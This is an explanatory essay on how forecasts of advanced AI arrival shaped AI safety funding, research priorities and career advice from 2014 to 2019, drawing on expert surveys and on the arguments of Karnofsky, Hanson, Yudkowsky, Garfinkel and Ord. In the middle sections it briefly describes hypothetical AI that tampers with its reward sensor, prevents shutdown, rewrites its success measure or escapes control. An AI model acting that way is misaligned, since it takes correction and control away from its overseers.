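# How Expected Arrival Dates for Advanced AI Shaped Safety Priorities and Career Advice, 2014 to 2019

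## The AI safety field and its expected dates in 2014

AI safety is research that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Its main concern is AI that could match or surpass people at most intellectual work. Interest in the field rose quickly after 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people, pursuing a badly specified goal, could escape its makers' control and cause human extinction. Readers who found this plausible had to decide how to respond without knowing when such a machine would exist.

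A mathematics student who finished a degree in 2015 and wanted to help with AI safety could immediately start technical safety research, which people in the field call direct work. The student could also first spend five or six years on a doctorate in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. A third option was to recruit other people, which is a form of field-building, or work that increases the number, skill or funding of those who will later do direct work. The best option depended heavily on when advanced AI would arrive. If it was ten years away, a six-year doctorate would leave four years to use the training. If it was fifty years away, the doctorate would take up a small share of the remaining time, and a few able people recruited in 2015 might each contribute decades of research.

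In AI safety, a timeline is a person's or group's beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive, ideally stated as probabilities that it will arrive by particular dates. Between 2014 and 2019, having short timelines usually meant expecting it within about 20 years.

### The organisations

Two small institutes did nearly all AI safety work in 2014. One was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005 and whose early research dealt largely with the ethics of human enhancement. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) recounts that Bostrom began a book in 2009 on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-run prospects, and that its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. It usually took up an overlooked topic,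 showed that progress was possible, attracted people to it and then moved on. By FHI's own account, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had worried about smarter-than-human machines since the early 2000s and did mathematical research on how to make them safe. According to MIRI's *2014 in review* (2015), it hired two full-time research fellows in 2014 and published an overview of its research agenda for newcomers. It also launched MIRIx, a programme of study groups for mathematicians and computer scientists, which had 14 active groups by the following March. MIRI held only one research workshop that year, partly to leave more time for recruiting, so it was already giving up some direct work to build the field. Malo (2016),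 in *2015 in review*, explained that signs of rising interest in 2014 had prompted MIRI to plan a larger research team. The responses to *Superintelligence* and to a conference on the future of AI, held by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Boston, then suggested that MIRI could grow faster, though nobody there was sure how much faster.

Open Philanthropy had money to give and was still choosing its causes. It began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a joint project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

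The fourth organisation, 80,000 Hours, advises people on how to do good with their careers and is named after the number of hours in a typical working life. It belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to help others most. It advised people like the mathematics student of 2015.

### Money and people

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015), a first overview of the subject, put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each. The FHI figure, from 2013, covered all of the institute's interests, so it overstates the effort on AI. The largest new sum came from Elon Musk, who gave FLI $10 million in 2015 to distribute as research grants. FLI received more than 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total, which shows that many researchers were willing to work on the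 subject if funded.

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) lists annual funding of $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, with a forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. In 2017, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours gave similar figures of $3 million for 2015 and $9 million for 2017, and estimated that the world spent over 100 times as much on speeding up AI.

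Spending probably grew faster than research. The AI Impacts count estimates that a safety researcher at a technology company costs $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing, so a person who left a thinly funded nonprofit for the AI company OpenAI could cost about ten times as much while doing much the same work. Several researchers made such moves. The count also leaves out mainstream computer science that might help, such as methods for verifying that software does what its designers intended.

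Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world worked directly on the problem, and there were even fewer full-time technical researchers. At the end of 2016, MIRI had the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. AI Impacts counts the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at Google DeepMind and roughly one each at OpenAI and Google Brain. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* reports a later estimate by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, of about 30 safety researchers in 2017. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 600 people in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and other non-technical work. These counts depend a good deal on who is considered to be working on safety, but a newcomer's prospects in a field of 30 are very different from those in a field of 600.

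### Where the dates came from

GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours all cited the same survey for their dates, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013, they wrote to 549 people: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Each respondent named the years by which such a machine would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing, assuming science continued without major disruption. They received 170 replies.

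A median of 2040 for the 50% chance means that half of those who named a year chose one before 2040 and half chose a later one. The table lists these medians alongside the results of a larger survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2016.

| Survey and target | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups: most professions | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
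| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors: most professions | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Grace and colleagues: every task | 352 of 1,634 | 2025 | 2061 | not reported |

The ten-year gap between 2040 and 2050 arose because the largest block of replies, 72 of the 170, came from the conferences on artificial general intelligence. Participants in those conferences had committed themselves to building human-level AI, and their median was 2040. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. Müller and Bostrom had also organised the conferences from which 115 of the replies came, so those respondents knew who was asking.

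In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2015) set aside almost every survey of the subject. He found that in most of them the respondents were mainly not AI scientists, were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or had not been selected by an objective rule. The only survey that met his criteria was Müller and Bostrom's survey of the most-cited AI authors, but it had just 29 respondents. Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 of the non-respondents for an answer, and the two who replied gave earlier dates than the original group. This is slight evidence that sceptics had not declined to answer in large numbers.

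The answers also varied widely. Among the most-cited authors, the median year for a 50% chance was 2050, but the mean was 2072 because a few respondents named years centuries away. Across all groups, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never" for the year of a 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom excluded those answers from the averages, so the 90% dates leave out the most doubtful respondents.

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues used a better sample, writing to researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. They also asked about a harder target, unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. As one would expect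 for a harder target, the 50% date was 11 years later than the one from the most-cited authors, but the 10% date barely changed.

### How much the answers could bear

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's work on the question, put little weight on these surveys. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called the replies "essentially off-the-cuff". Respondents had made little or no attempt to model what drives progress or to break the question into smaller ones that somebody could investigate, and forecasters generally regard both steps as important for hard predictions. He thought the dates could be too early, because people who answer such surveys may be unusually enthusiastic about AI. They could also be too late, because respondents may extrapolate from a period when the field was small and poorly funded, and so miss the effect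 of the money and researchers then entering it.

Grace and colleagues' results support him, though they published after he wrote. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every task. The two questions are nearly equivalent, and if anything the answer for tasks should be later, since occupations consist of tasks. Yet the date for a 50% chance was 45 years away for tasks and 122 years away for occupations. A researcher with a worked-out model of AI progress would hardly change their answer by 77 years because of wording. Smaller changes in wording also mattered, as respondents gave earlier dates when asked for the year that matches a probability than when asked for the probability that matches a year.

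In the survey, neither citation count nor seniority predicted a researcher's dates, but region of undergraduate study did. The 50% date was 30 years away for respondents who had studied in Asia and 74 years away for those who had studied in North America. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that when researchers surveyed some of the same respondents again in 2019, their collective 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

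Muehlhauser suspected that many such forecasts come from people who have no idea when a technology will arrive, and who say 10 to 50 years because anything sooner seems reckless and anything later seems overconfident. His own 70% interval for human-level AI was 10 to 120 years, and he said that if he forgot those figures and someone asked again, he might well say 15 to 90.

A student in 2015 could not tell from the surveys whether to plan for 2025 or 2065. But the early dates were hard to dismiss, because a good share of the experts gave them some weight. Karnofsky reached a similar position through long discussions with a few AI researchers. He estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy uses that term for AI that brings a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution.

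### Choosing under uncertainty

Nearly everyone in this debate reasoned by expected value, so a 10% chance mattered to them. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, which is higher than that of a project certain to save 50. Wiblin pointed out that people use the same reasoning when they buy fire insurance without being sure that their house will burn down.

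The comparison has to concern the next researcher or dollar, since nobody controls the whole field. If 30 people already work on a problem, the question for the student is what a thirty-first would add. Additions usually have what economists call diminishing returns, meaning each achieves less than the one before, because earlier researchers have taken the easiest and most useful work.

To compare whole problems, 80,000 Hours used a test with three parts, and Open Philanthropy used much the same test under slightly different names. Scale is the size of the problem: as 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* points out, about 800 million people live in extreme poverty worldwide, while 40 million live in relative poverty in the United States. Neglectedness is how little effort a problem receives: the United States spends $1.7 trillion a year on welfare, and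 all countries together spend under $200 billion on overseas aid. Solvability is how far extra effort would go: 80,000 Hours guessed in 2017 that doubling the work on AI safety would cut the risk by about 1%. With suitable units the three multiply together:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

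The last factor, neglectedness, depends only on how much others spend. A donor who gave $1 million to AI safety in 2015, when the field spent about $3 million, increased its spending by a third. The same gift in 2017, on top of $9 million, increased it by a ninth.

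## Whether it was too early to work on AI safety

Extra money for a small, neglected field does a lot of good only if it can pay for useful work. In 2015 some prominent AI researchers thought that money for AI safety could not yet do so because the danger was too far off. The best-known remark came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and worked on it at Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from February 2015, Ng saw no "realistic path" from the systems he was building to machines that could wipe out humanity. In a remark that Karnofsky later quoted, Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, but it was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".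 He was still making the comparison a year later, according to Higginbotham's *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016).

The argument behind the joke has three premises:

1. Advanced AI is a long way off.
2. The people who eventually build it will use methods very different from today's.
3. Today's safety research depends on today's methods, so it will be useless by then.

If all three are true, people should leave the problem alone until advanced AI is closer.

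Before 2016 Karnofsky himself gave considerable weight to a version of this view. He thought the important approaches would change so much by the time transformative AI arrived that earlier technical work would very probably be irrelevant. His version was more careful than Ng's because it left a small chance that early work would be useful, which can still matter when the stakes are high enough.

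The advice to wait also assumes, though neither man said so, that people will recognise the right moment to start and still have enough time. The comparison to overpopulation suits this assumption because overpopulation builds up over decades and is easy to measure.

### The chance that advanced AI comes early

Karnofsky granted that Ng might be right about some forms of advanced AI, but he found no systematic argument for such distant dates. His own estimate of a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years changed how he saw the objection. Methods take time to change, so if transformative AI arrives that soon, its builders may well use something close to the methods of 2016. Research on those methods would then have a fair chance of applying to it.

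As an invented example, suppose that a piece of technical research has a 30% chance of being relevant if advanced AI arrives within 20 years and a 2% chance if it arrives later. If the probability of early arrival is 10%, the overall chance of relevance is 0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 2%, or 4.8%. The unlikely early case accounts for more than three-fifths of that. Someone who planned around the most likely date would put the chance at 2% and could reasonably give up on the research.

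Wiblin gave much the same answer in the 80,000 Hours profile of 2017. The surveys suggested a chance of perhaps 10% that human-level AI would arrive in 10 to 20 years, and he thought safety work was worth starting immediately in case it did. Both replies reject the premise that advanced AI is a long way off, or at least that anyone can be sure of it. But Wiblin's comparison with fire insurance supports only research that would help if AI came early.

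### Research that outlasts today's methods

Karnofsky also changed his mind because, after more conversations about open technical problems, he came to think that a substantial amount of research was worth doing regardless of when advanced AI might arrive. One of his examples was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to maximize a numerical reward. A program that DeepMind built to play Atari games used the game score as its reward, and it played well. A much more capable program acting in the real world could get more reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it and stopping anyone from switching the program off. Early tests might not reveal the problem, because a weaker program could not do this.

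This fault comes from the reward, so it could appear in any future system that learns from a reward, however different its code. This is an argument against the premise that safety research depends on today's methods. Karnofsky added that such work could help even if the solutions did not last, because concrete problems attract people who will be needed later.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, had made a similar case in *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work* (2015), which readers of the forum LessWrong discussed in a thread titled *SSC Discussion*. He was over 95% confident that human-level AI would eventually come, that far more capable AI would follow, and that human survival would then depend on its goals. He was only about 50% confident that useful research was possible in 2015 and that people should start it then. His commenters mostly objected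 to this last claim. One comparison was to Alan Turing trying to stop computer hacking in 1945, when his best idea might have been to lock the punch cards in a box that German spies could not reach.

Alexander answered that researchers should identify faults that affect broad classes of minds, and that nobody was proposing to write software for an AI of 2075. He gave the example of people who can press a button to stimulate electrodes in their brain's reward centres. They will press it thousands of times an hour and lose interest in everything else. He also recalled hearing of a program that similarly rewrote its own measure of success. He compared the work to research on faster-than-light travel. Nobody can build a ship that goes even half as fast as light, but physicists already know that relativity is the main obstacle, and that knowledge would give a head start to engineers who urgently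 needed a faster-than-light ship.

The weak point is that he had to guess what future AI would have in common with the AI of 2015. He made the modest guess that it would use either reinforcement learning or formal mathematical decision-making, and said he would be very surprised if it used neither. Still, describing a fault does not fix it, and early work may not be able to offer much more than a good description.

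Wiblin's other reply applied even if human-level AI was at least 50 years away. Nobody knew how hard it would be to control such a system, and the solution might need a series of insights that had to come one after another. Researchers call the number of these sequential steps a problem's serial depth. Completing more of them early would improve the chance of finishing the rest in a rush once the nature of advanced AI becomes clear.

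### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had a stronger argument for delay, because it required only that the same effort would achieve more later, not that early work was useless. He set it out most fully in September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He argued that people will know more about the problem later and that resources saved now will have grown. For example, a fund that earns 5% a year after inflation grows more than elevenfold in 50 years.

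Hanson also thought that people rarely foresee failures from an abstract description. Engineers do anticipate accidents that never happen, but they work from a specific plan, as when the designers of a nuclear plant ask what follows if a particular pipe bursts. He told his interviewers that it would have been absurd to build a field of experts on nuclear war or social media addiction in the year 1000, because a field is worth building only shortly before people need it. He worried, too, that early warnings would use up public trust. Space colonisation enthusiasts have been announcing for 50 years that the time is now, and the public may no longer listen when they are right.

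Whether it was too early to work on AI safety depends largely on when advanced AI would arrive. Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He distrusted researchers' dates for AI in general and preferred to ask how far their own specialty had come in 20 years, since they know its unsolved problems well. Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, suggested that these longer dates explained much of his disagreement with people who worked on AI risk. Progress since then has been far faster than he expected, which is strong evidence against his dates but weaker evidence against his claim that safety work gets easier once there are real systems to examine. He argued for delaying safety work again in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022).

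In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), Hanson allowed one large exception for "foom", a scenario in which one small team's system improves itself until, within hours or months, it is more powerful than the rest of the world combined. There would be no period of visible trouble to learn from, so any useful work would have to be done beforehand. If foom were two centuries away on average and equally likely to come in any year, the chance for next year would be 1 in 200, which he agreed was high enough to justify doing something. But he thought foom unlikely, because most innovation consists of many small improvements. Without it, he expected law, competition, social norms and politics to restrain AI systems much as they restrain companies and governments, which are already more powerful than any individual.

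Wei Dai, an independent writer on AI safety, answered him in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, drafted in August 2017 and posted later. Dai argued that people could lose control without an explosion in AI capabilities. He thought that building an AI that shares human values would likely cost more than building one that does not, so if AIs that don't share them come first, those that do may never catch up. The first AIs could then gain control of the economy over a period that is long for them but short for people.

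In the discussion that followed, Hanson said that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources devoted to it and much less on time. Others doubted this. One wrote that fifty mediocre physicists would not have found general relativity, and that fifty Einsteins would not have found it fifty times as fast. Dai added that researchers' work cannot be saved for later, because a researcher who does something else today does not cause an additional one to exist in 2060. Hanson's reasoning applies better to money, which can be saved, but Dai thought that by the time there were clear warnings there would be plenty of money and still too few people able to use it. Dai conceded that he knew of no really good argument for human-level AI within a few decades. His own reason for starting was that the safest approaches might require answers to philosophical questions that could take a century.

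### Whether anyone would know when to start

For the time being, Hanson wanted a small group to watch for signs that AI was getting close, and to alert everyone else when it was time to build a field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had already argued that no such alert would work. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) recommended, disputes the assumption that people will recognise the right moment.

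Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thought the students in groups were mainly afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people can leave without embarrassment because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected that signs of advanced AI would always be like the smoke, and that experts could dispute each one until it arrived.

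Yudkowsky also argued that a technology can feel distant to its own inventors until shortly before it works. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he supervised one. At a conference, most members of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He saw no reason to trust their predictions about decades if they could not say with confidence what was impossible in two years.

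Wright and Fermi are only two cases, and both inventors were wrong. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. The examples show that an expert's sense of how far off an invention is tends to be a poor guide to when it will arrive, though not that advanced AI is near. This weakens the case for Hanson's method of asking experienced researchers how far they have come.

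Yudkowsky also argued that anyone who wants to wait should have a schedule. In an example he borrowed from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, astronomers see an alien spaceship that will land in 30 years. People would start thinking about it that day, and anyone who proposed waiting would have to say what should begin when. Hanson partly met this demand by suggesting that people keep a list of the problems AI can and cannot yet handle and track how automated American jobs become. He did not say what result should prompt the work to begin. But his plan requires only that enough funders and researchers trust the people tracking progress, and Yudkowsky's essay gives less reason to think such trust is impossible than to think worldwide agreement on a signal is.

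### Whether early workers can steer a technology

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, raised a different doubt in his talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel 2018). He questioned whether early work could change the outcome, even if AI was certain to transform the world. He asked his audience to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well. The Industrial Revolution mattered enormously, but it is still hard to name anything this man could have done that would have had a predictable good effect on the world today. The same is true of the early days of the wheel, steel and electricity. Garfinkel was not persuaded by the claim that AI was too far off for anyone to work on it, because nobody could be confident about dates, and he thought it hard to put the chance of major developments within 30 years below about 1%.

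On this view, early work needs to influence something that could go either way and will then stay that way for a long time. Garfinkel considered three possibilities. AI might make war between great powers more likely, but even a fairly large war might not alter the distant future. Early decisions about AI might become permanent, but very few past decisions have lasted for centuries, and people could seldom have known at the time which ones would be good. AI systems might also cause accidents severe enough to derail civilisation, which he thought plausible but poorly argued in print. When a questioner suggested that AI was different because people might hand over control to it for good, he agreed that this could happen eventually. But if the handover took a thousand years, he was not optimistic that people working in 2018 could do much to shape it. *Does 80,000 Hours focus too much on AI risk?*,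 published anonymously, similarly argued that distant arrival would greatly reduce what effective altruists could achieve.

Garfinkel did not conclude that people should stop working on AI safety. He knew of no cause with a sure way to improve the distant future, and AI offered at least some plausible ways that very few people were working on. His doubt is hardest to answer for politics and institutions, where nobody in 2018 could say which early choices would last. It applies less to research on accidents, because researchers can find and possibly fix specific faults in how machines learn.

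### Arrival after 15, 50 and 200 years

Whether it was too early in 2015 depends on the arrival date, and on the kind of work.

If advanced AI arrives in 2030, the objection that it was too early mostly fails. The best argument for the objection is that tools change quickly. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years it takes before one graduate student can do in a week anything the whole field can do with neural networks today, and the most common answer was five. But the advances he listed, such as faster chips and better training procedures, were all improvements to neural networks. Code from 2015 would be obsolete by 2030, but findings about how such systems go wrong could still apply. A student who began a six-year doctorate in 2015 would have nine years to use it. Waiting works worst in this case, because a warning in 2025 would leave less time than the doctorate takes.

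If advanced AI arrives in 2065, most technical work on the machine learning of 2015 will probably be useless by then. It is hard to predict that far ahead which research will prove useful, a difficulty the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord called nearsightedness. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines than itself and so leave human intelligence far behind. Bostrom was still working from that idea in 2014, whereas a safety technique for the computers of 1965 would have been worthless. So the broad faults Alexander described have a good chance of still being relevant in 2065, as do the early steps of a long chain of insights. Someone who was 25 in 2015 would be 75 and would matter mainly through the students they had taught.

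If advanced AI arrives in 2215, Hanson is largely right that it was too early to work on safety. The field would have to keep recruiting researchers for about seven generations before anyone needed their work, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) lasted 19 years. Perhaps only the most abstract questions would stay relevant. Alexander's example was Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should decide how a person lives. It raises a problem for any machine that calculates expected value. People had worked on it for 345 years without finding a general solution, so an abstract question can stay relevant for centuries, and a long head start does not guarantee an answer.

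Even Hanson, who expected something like that last case, thought some people should work on AI safety. He said that 10 might be enough to think about future problems in the abstract, and that 100 was probably enough. Wiblin estimated that the whole field still had fewer than 100 people in 2017, so Hanson could accept a field of roughly its existing size. He objected to the much larger number of people who talked about AI risk, and to plans for expanding the field long before anyone needed it.

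## The case for building the field first

Toby Ord, Bostrom's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, had already recommended the kind of expansion that Hanson objected to. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014), like Hanson, thought that most research on a distant danger should wait. But he thought the years before the danger were the best time to recruit and train people and work out what they should do. He wanted people trying to reduce existential risk to put more effort into this preparation over the following decade, and to do more direct work on particular risks in the decades after that.

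### Five ways in which timing matters

Ord's main reason for waiting was nearsightedness, the difficulty of knowing far in advance which work will be useful. He imagined a woman who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that another danger, or another part of the AI problem, mattered more. Mainstream AI researchers might have done her work anyway, or her time might have been better spent on the regulation of AI research. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but she could have waited until she knew more. Ord concluded that, other things being equal, an hour of work is worth more the later it is done.

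Ord's other four considerations favour starting early. One is course setting, which means finding out whether a group is heading in the right direction and turning it if it is not. His example was a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it should be training people who can work on any of them. The movement loses little if it notices the mistake in its second year, but by the twentieth it has a generation of people with the wrong skills.

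Self-improvement brings benefits for longer if it happens sooner. Someone who retires at 65 has 43 years to use a degree finished at 22, but only 20 years to use one finished at 45. Ord also counted better time management and political influence as self-improvement, provided the gain lasts and takes little effort to keep up. Organisations can improve themselves too, for instance by becoming less likely to collapse.

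Growth is work that increases the amount of labour available later. Earnings invested at a few percent a year after inflation can buy about twice as much labour in two or three decades as they would today. Recruiting can do better, because some recruits will recruit others. The essay *How valuable is movement growth* gives the example of a surgeon who discovers that surgeons who wash their hands lose fewer patients. The surgeon can wash before each operation, or can also spend time persuading other surgeons to do it. Ord thought a movement might grow by more than 10% a year until it had reached most of the people who were easily interested, and that one early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work.

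Ord had two reservations about growth. A movement that expands too fast may lose its values, fill up with people who add little, or fall apart. Growth also stops eventually. An organisation that goes from raising $10,000 a year to raising $1 million a year and then stays there has made one large improvement, but its growth no longer compounds. Ord thought it better to treat such cases as self-improvement.

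The last consideration is serial depth, the extent to which work has to be done in sequence. If AI safety needs a long series of discoveries, each depending on the one before, hiring a thousand researchers in the final year will not produce them. Ord was least sure of this consideration, because examples from business suggested that people need to start only a couple of years ahead, and because an early start might be on the wrong problem. Those examples probably understate the lead time for safety research, since a company building a product usually knows roughly what the steps are. Wiblin later gave serial depth more weight.

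Nearsightedness matters least for resources that people can use for almost anything, such as money, political influence and committed supporters. A researcher who has spent ten years on the wrong risk has lost much of that time, but a donor who has saved for ten years can give to something else. Ord therefore thought that people should build up general resources early and do direct work later, while leaving enough time for steps that must be done in sequence.

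### Less than a tenth, and ten times as much

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He also thought it quite plausible that labour spent on growth or course setting would produce ten times as much value. If both figures are relative to an hour of later research, an hour of recruiting in 2014 was worth more than a hundred hours of research that year.

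He did not break the tenth down, but made-up figures show how modest doubts can combine to produce it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a researcher has picked the right risk, a 50% chance that the approach is right if the risk is, and a 50% chance that nobody else would have done the work. Multiplying these leaves 12.5% of the research's value. If better tools would later let the researcher finish in half the time, the figure falls to about 6%. However, if each chance is 80% and the tools are no better, the research keeps about half its value. The size of the discount depends on how confused the field is, which was hard to judge in 2014.

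The case also depends on when advanced AI is expected. Ord took the median dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2040 and 2050, to mean that most of the risk from AI lay something like 25 to 35 years away. He called this a long time, which made specific research a poor bet and gave recruits many years to bring in others. He also thought there might well be more existential risk in the 22nd century than in the 21st.

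From this he concluded that the best career advice would change over time. At first it might be to help with movement building or course setting, later to accumulate flexible resources, and finally to do specialist technical work. The advice depends on the date rather than a person's stage of life, so a mathematics graduate might be told to recruit in 2015 but to do research in 2035.

The weakness in Ord's use of the survey is that he planned for the middle of the range, and his original text made no separate provision for AI that came early. Half of the probability fell before 2040, including a 10% chance by 2022. That was eight years after the essay, within the decade he set aside for the movement to prepare.

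### Growth over 10 years and over 30

If effort put into the field grows by 10% a year, an hour spent on recruiting becomes about 17 hours after 30 years (1.1³⁰), but only about 2.6 hours after ten (1.1¹⁰). At this rate, Ord's tenfold gain takes about 24 years, which fits the dates he was using. His hundred hours would take 48 years at the same rate, or 30 years at nearly 17%.

If AI is 30 years away and research done now is worth a tenth of later research, recruiting is worth about 170 times as much as doing research now. If AI is ten years away, researchers can see the problem better, so research done now might be worth half as much as later research. Recruiting would then be worth only about 5 times as much as doing research now.

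Ordinary losses would remove much of a 5 to 1 margin. If recruits spend half their time on training and further recruiting, and a third of them would have joined anyway, the 17 hours shrink to 5.8 and the 2.6 hours to just under 0.9. With ten years to go, someone who is twice as good at research as at recruiting should then do research. With 30 years to go, that person would have to be nearly 60 times as good. Ord's ranking is therefore very robust if AI is 30 years away, but if it is ten years away, the choice depends mostly on personal talent.

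Uncertainty about the date does not settle the choice either. If the two dates are equally likely, an hour of recruiting yields about ten hours on average, before any losses, but nearly nine-tenths of that average comes from the late case. Recruiting is therefore mostly a bet on late arrival, while research on the methods of the day mostly bets on an early one.

Ord's own dates soon moved closer. In a forum comment collected in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, he describes an exercise he ran in 2017 with well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, not including Bostrom. Eight people each drew a curve of their beliefs about when human-level AI would arrive, without seeing the others' curves. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034 three times, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle date, 2034, was also Ord's answer. At 10% growth, an hour of recruiting in 2017 would grow to about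 five hours over those 17 years, less than a third of what it would reach in 30 years.

The growth rate matters as much as the date. Ord's figure of a few percent a year was for invested money. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* finds that the number of technical staff at AI safety organisations grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025. The table shows how much an hour of work multiplies at each rate.

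| Yearly growth | After 10 years | After 17 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (invested money, on a good estimate) | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 10% (the illustration above) | 2.6 | 5.1 | 17 |
| 21% (technical safety staff, 2010 to 2025) | 6.7 | 26 | 304 |

The bottom row seems to favour Ord even if AI arrives early, but it overstates what a recruiter achieved because it gives the growth of the whole field, including people who would have joined anyway. Growth was slow until about 2020 and rapid afterwards, when AI systems were improving quickly and in public. Many of the later arrivals probably joined because of those systems, regardless of who had been recruiting in 2014. The figure of 304 also assumes 30 years of growth without the plateau Ord expected.

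### Early research as a way to recruit

Ord wanted some direct work to continue. He thought some specialist research might have to come early, to find out whether a risk was credible and which parts of it to study. Early research could also give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, who would do far more work than the small group that started it. And it would help raise money and keep people interested, since he thought a movement whose subject stayed abstract for long would be extremely difficult to maintain.

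Ord held that none of this changed the overall picture, because the main reason to do early research was still its effect on growth, self-improvement and course setting. His position is consistent, but it makes the advice harder to follow. A student who writes a good paper on a safety problem in 2015 may solve part of the problem and also draw in five other students, and nobody can divide the paper's value between the two. Karnofsky made much the same point about concrete problems in 2016. A funder that agreed entirely with Ord could still have spent most of its money on research.

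Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum pressed this point within two days of the essay's publication. One commenter argued that a movement needs something to gather around, and that people who do interesting research attract others interested in it, while people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk. Ord had allowed only that research helps a movement grow. The commenter's argument is stronger because it implies that field-building without research would recruit the wrong people.

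The same commenter thought that doing research teaches things that planning cannot. Software developers often build something small, see how it works and then decide what to do next, and the commenter wanted research and long reflection to go on side by side in the same way. Ord had partly granted this when he said that early research could help with course setting. But the point also counts against Ord's nearsightedness argument, because he wrote as if a better view of the problem would come with time, when some of that view comes only from people who have already worked on it. If everyone waits, the problem may stay unclear for longer.

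That reply also included two more practical points. First, a movement may disband or its members may lose interest before they do the research they planned for later decades, so it can be wise to use people while they are there. Second, people have different talents, so an excellent AI researcher should do AI research and an excellent evangelist should recruit. The second point fits the arithmetic above, in which a difference in talent can determine whether someone should do research or recruit if AI is ten years away, but hardly ever if it is 30.

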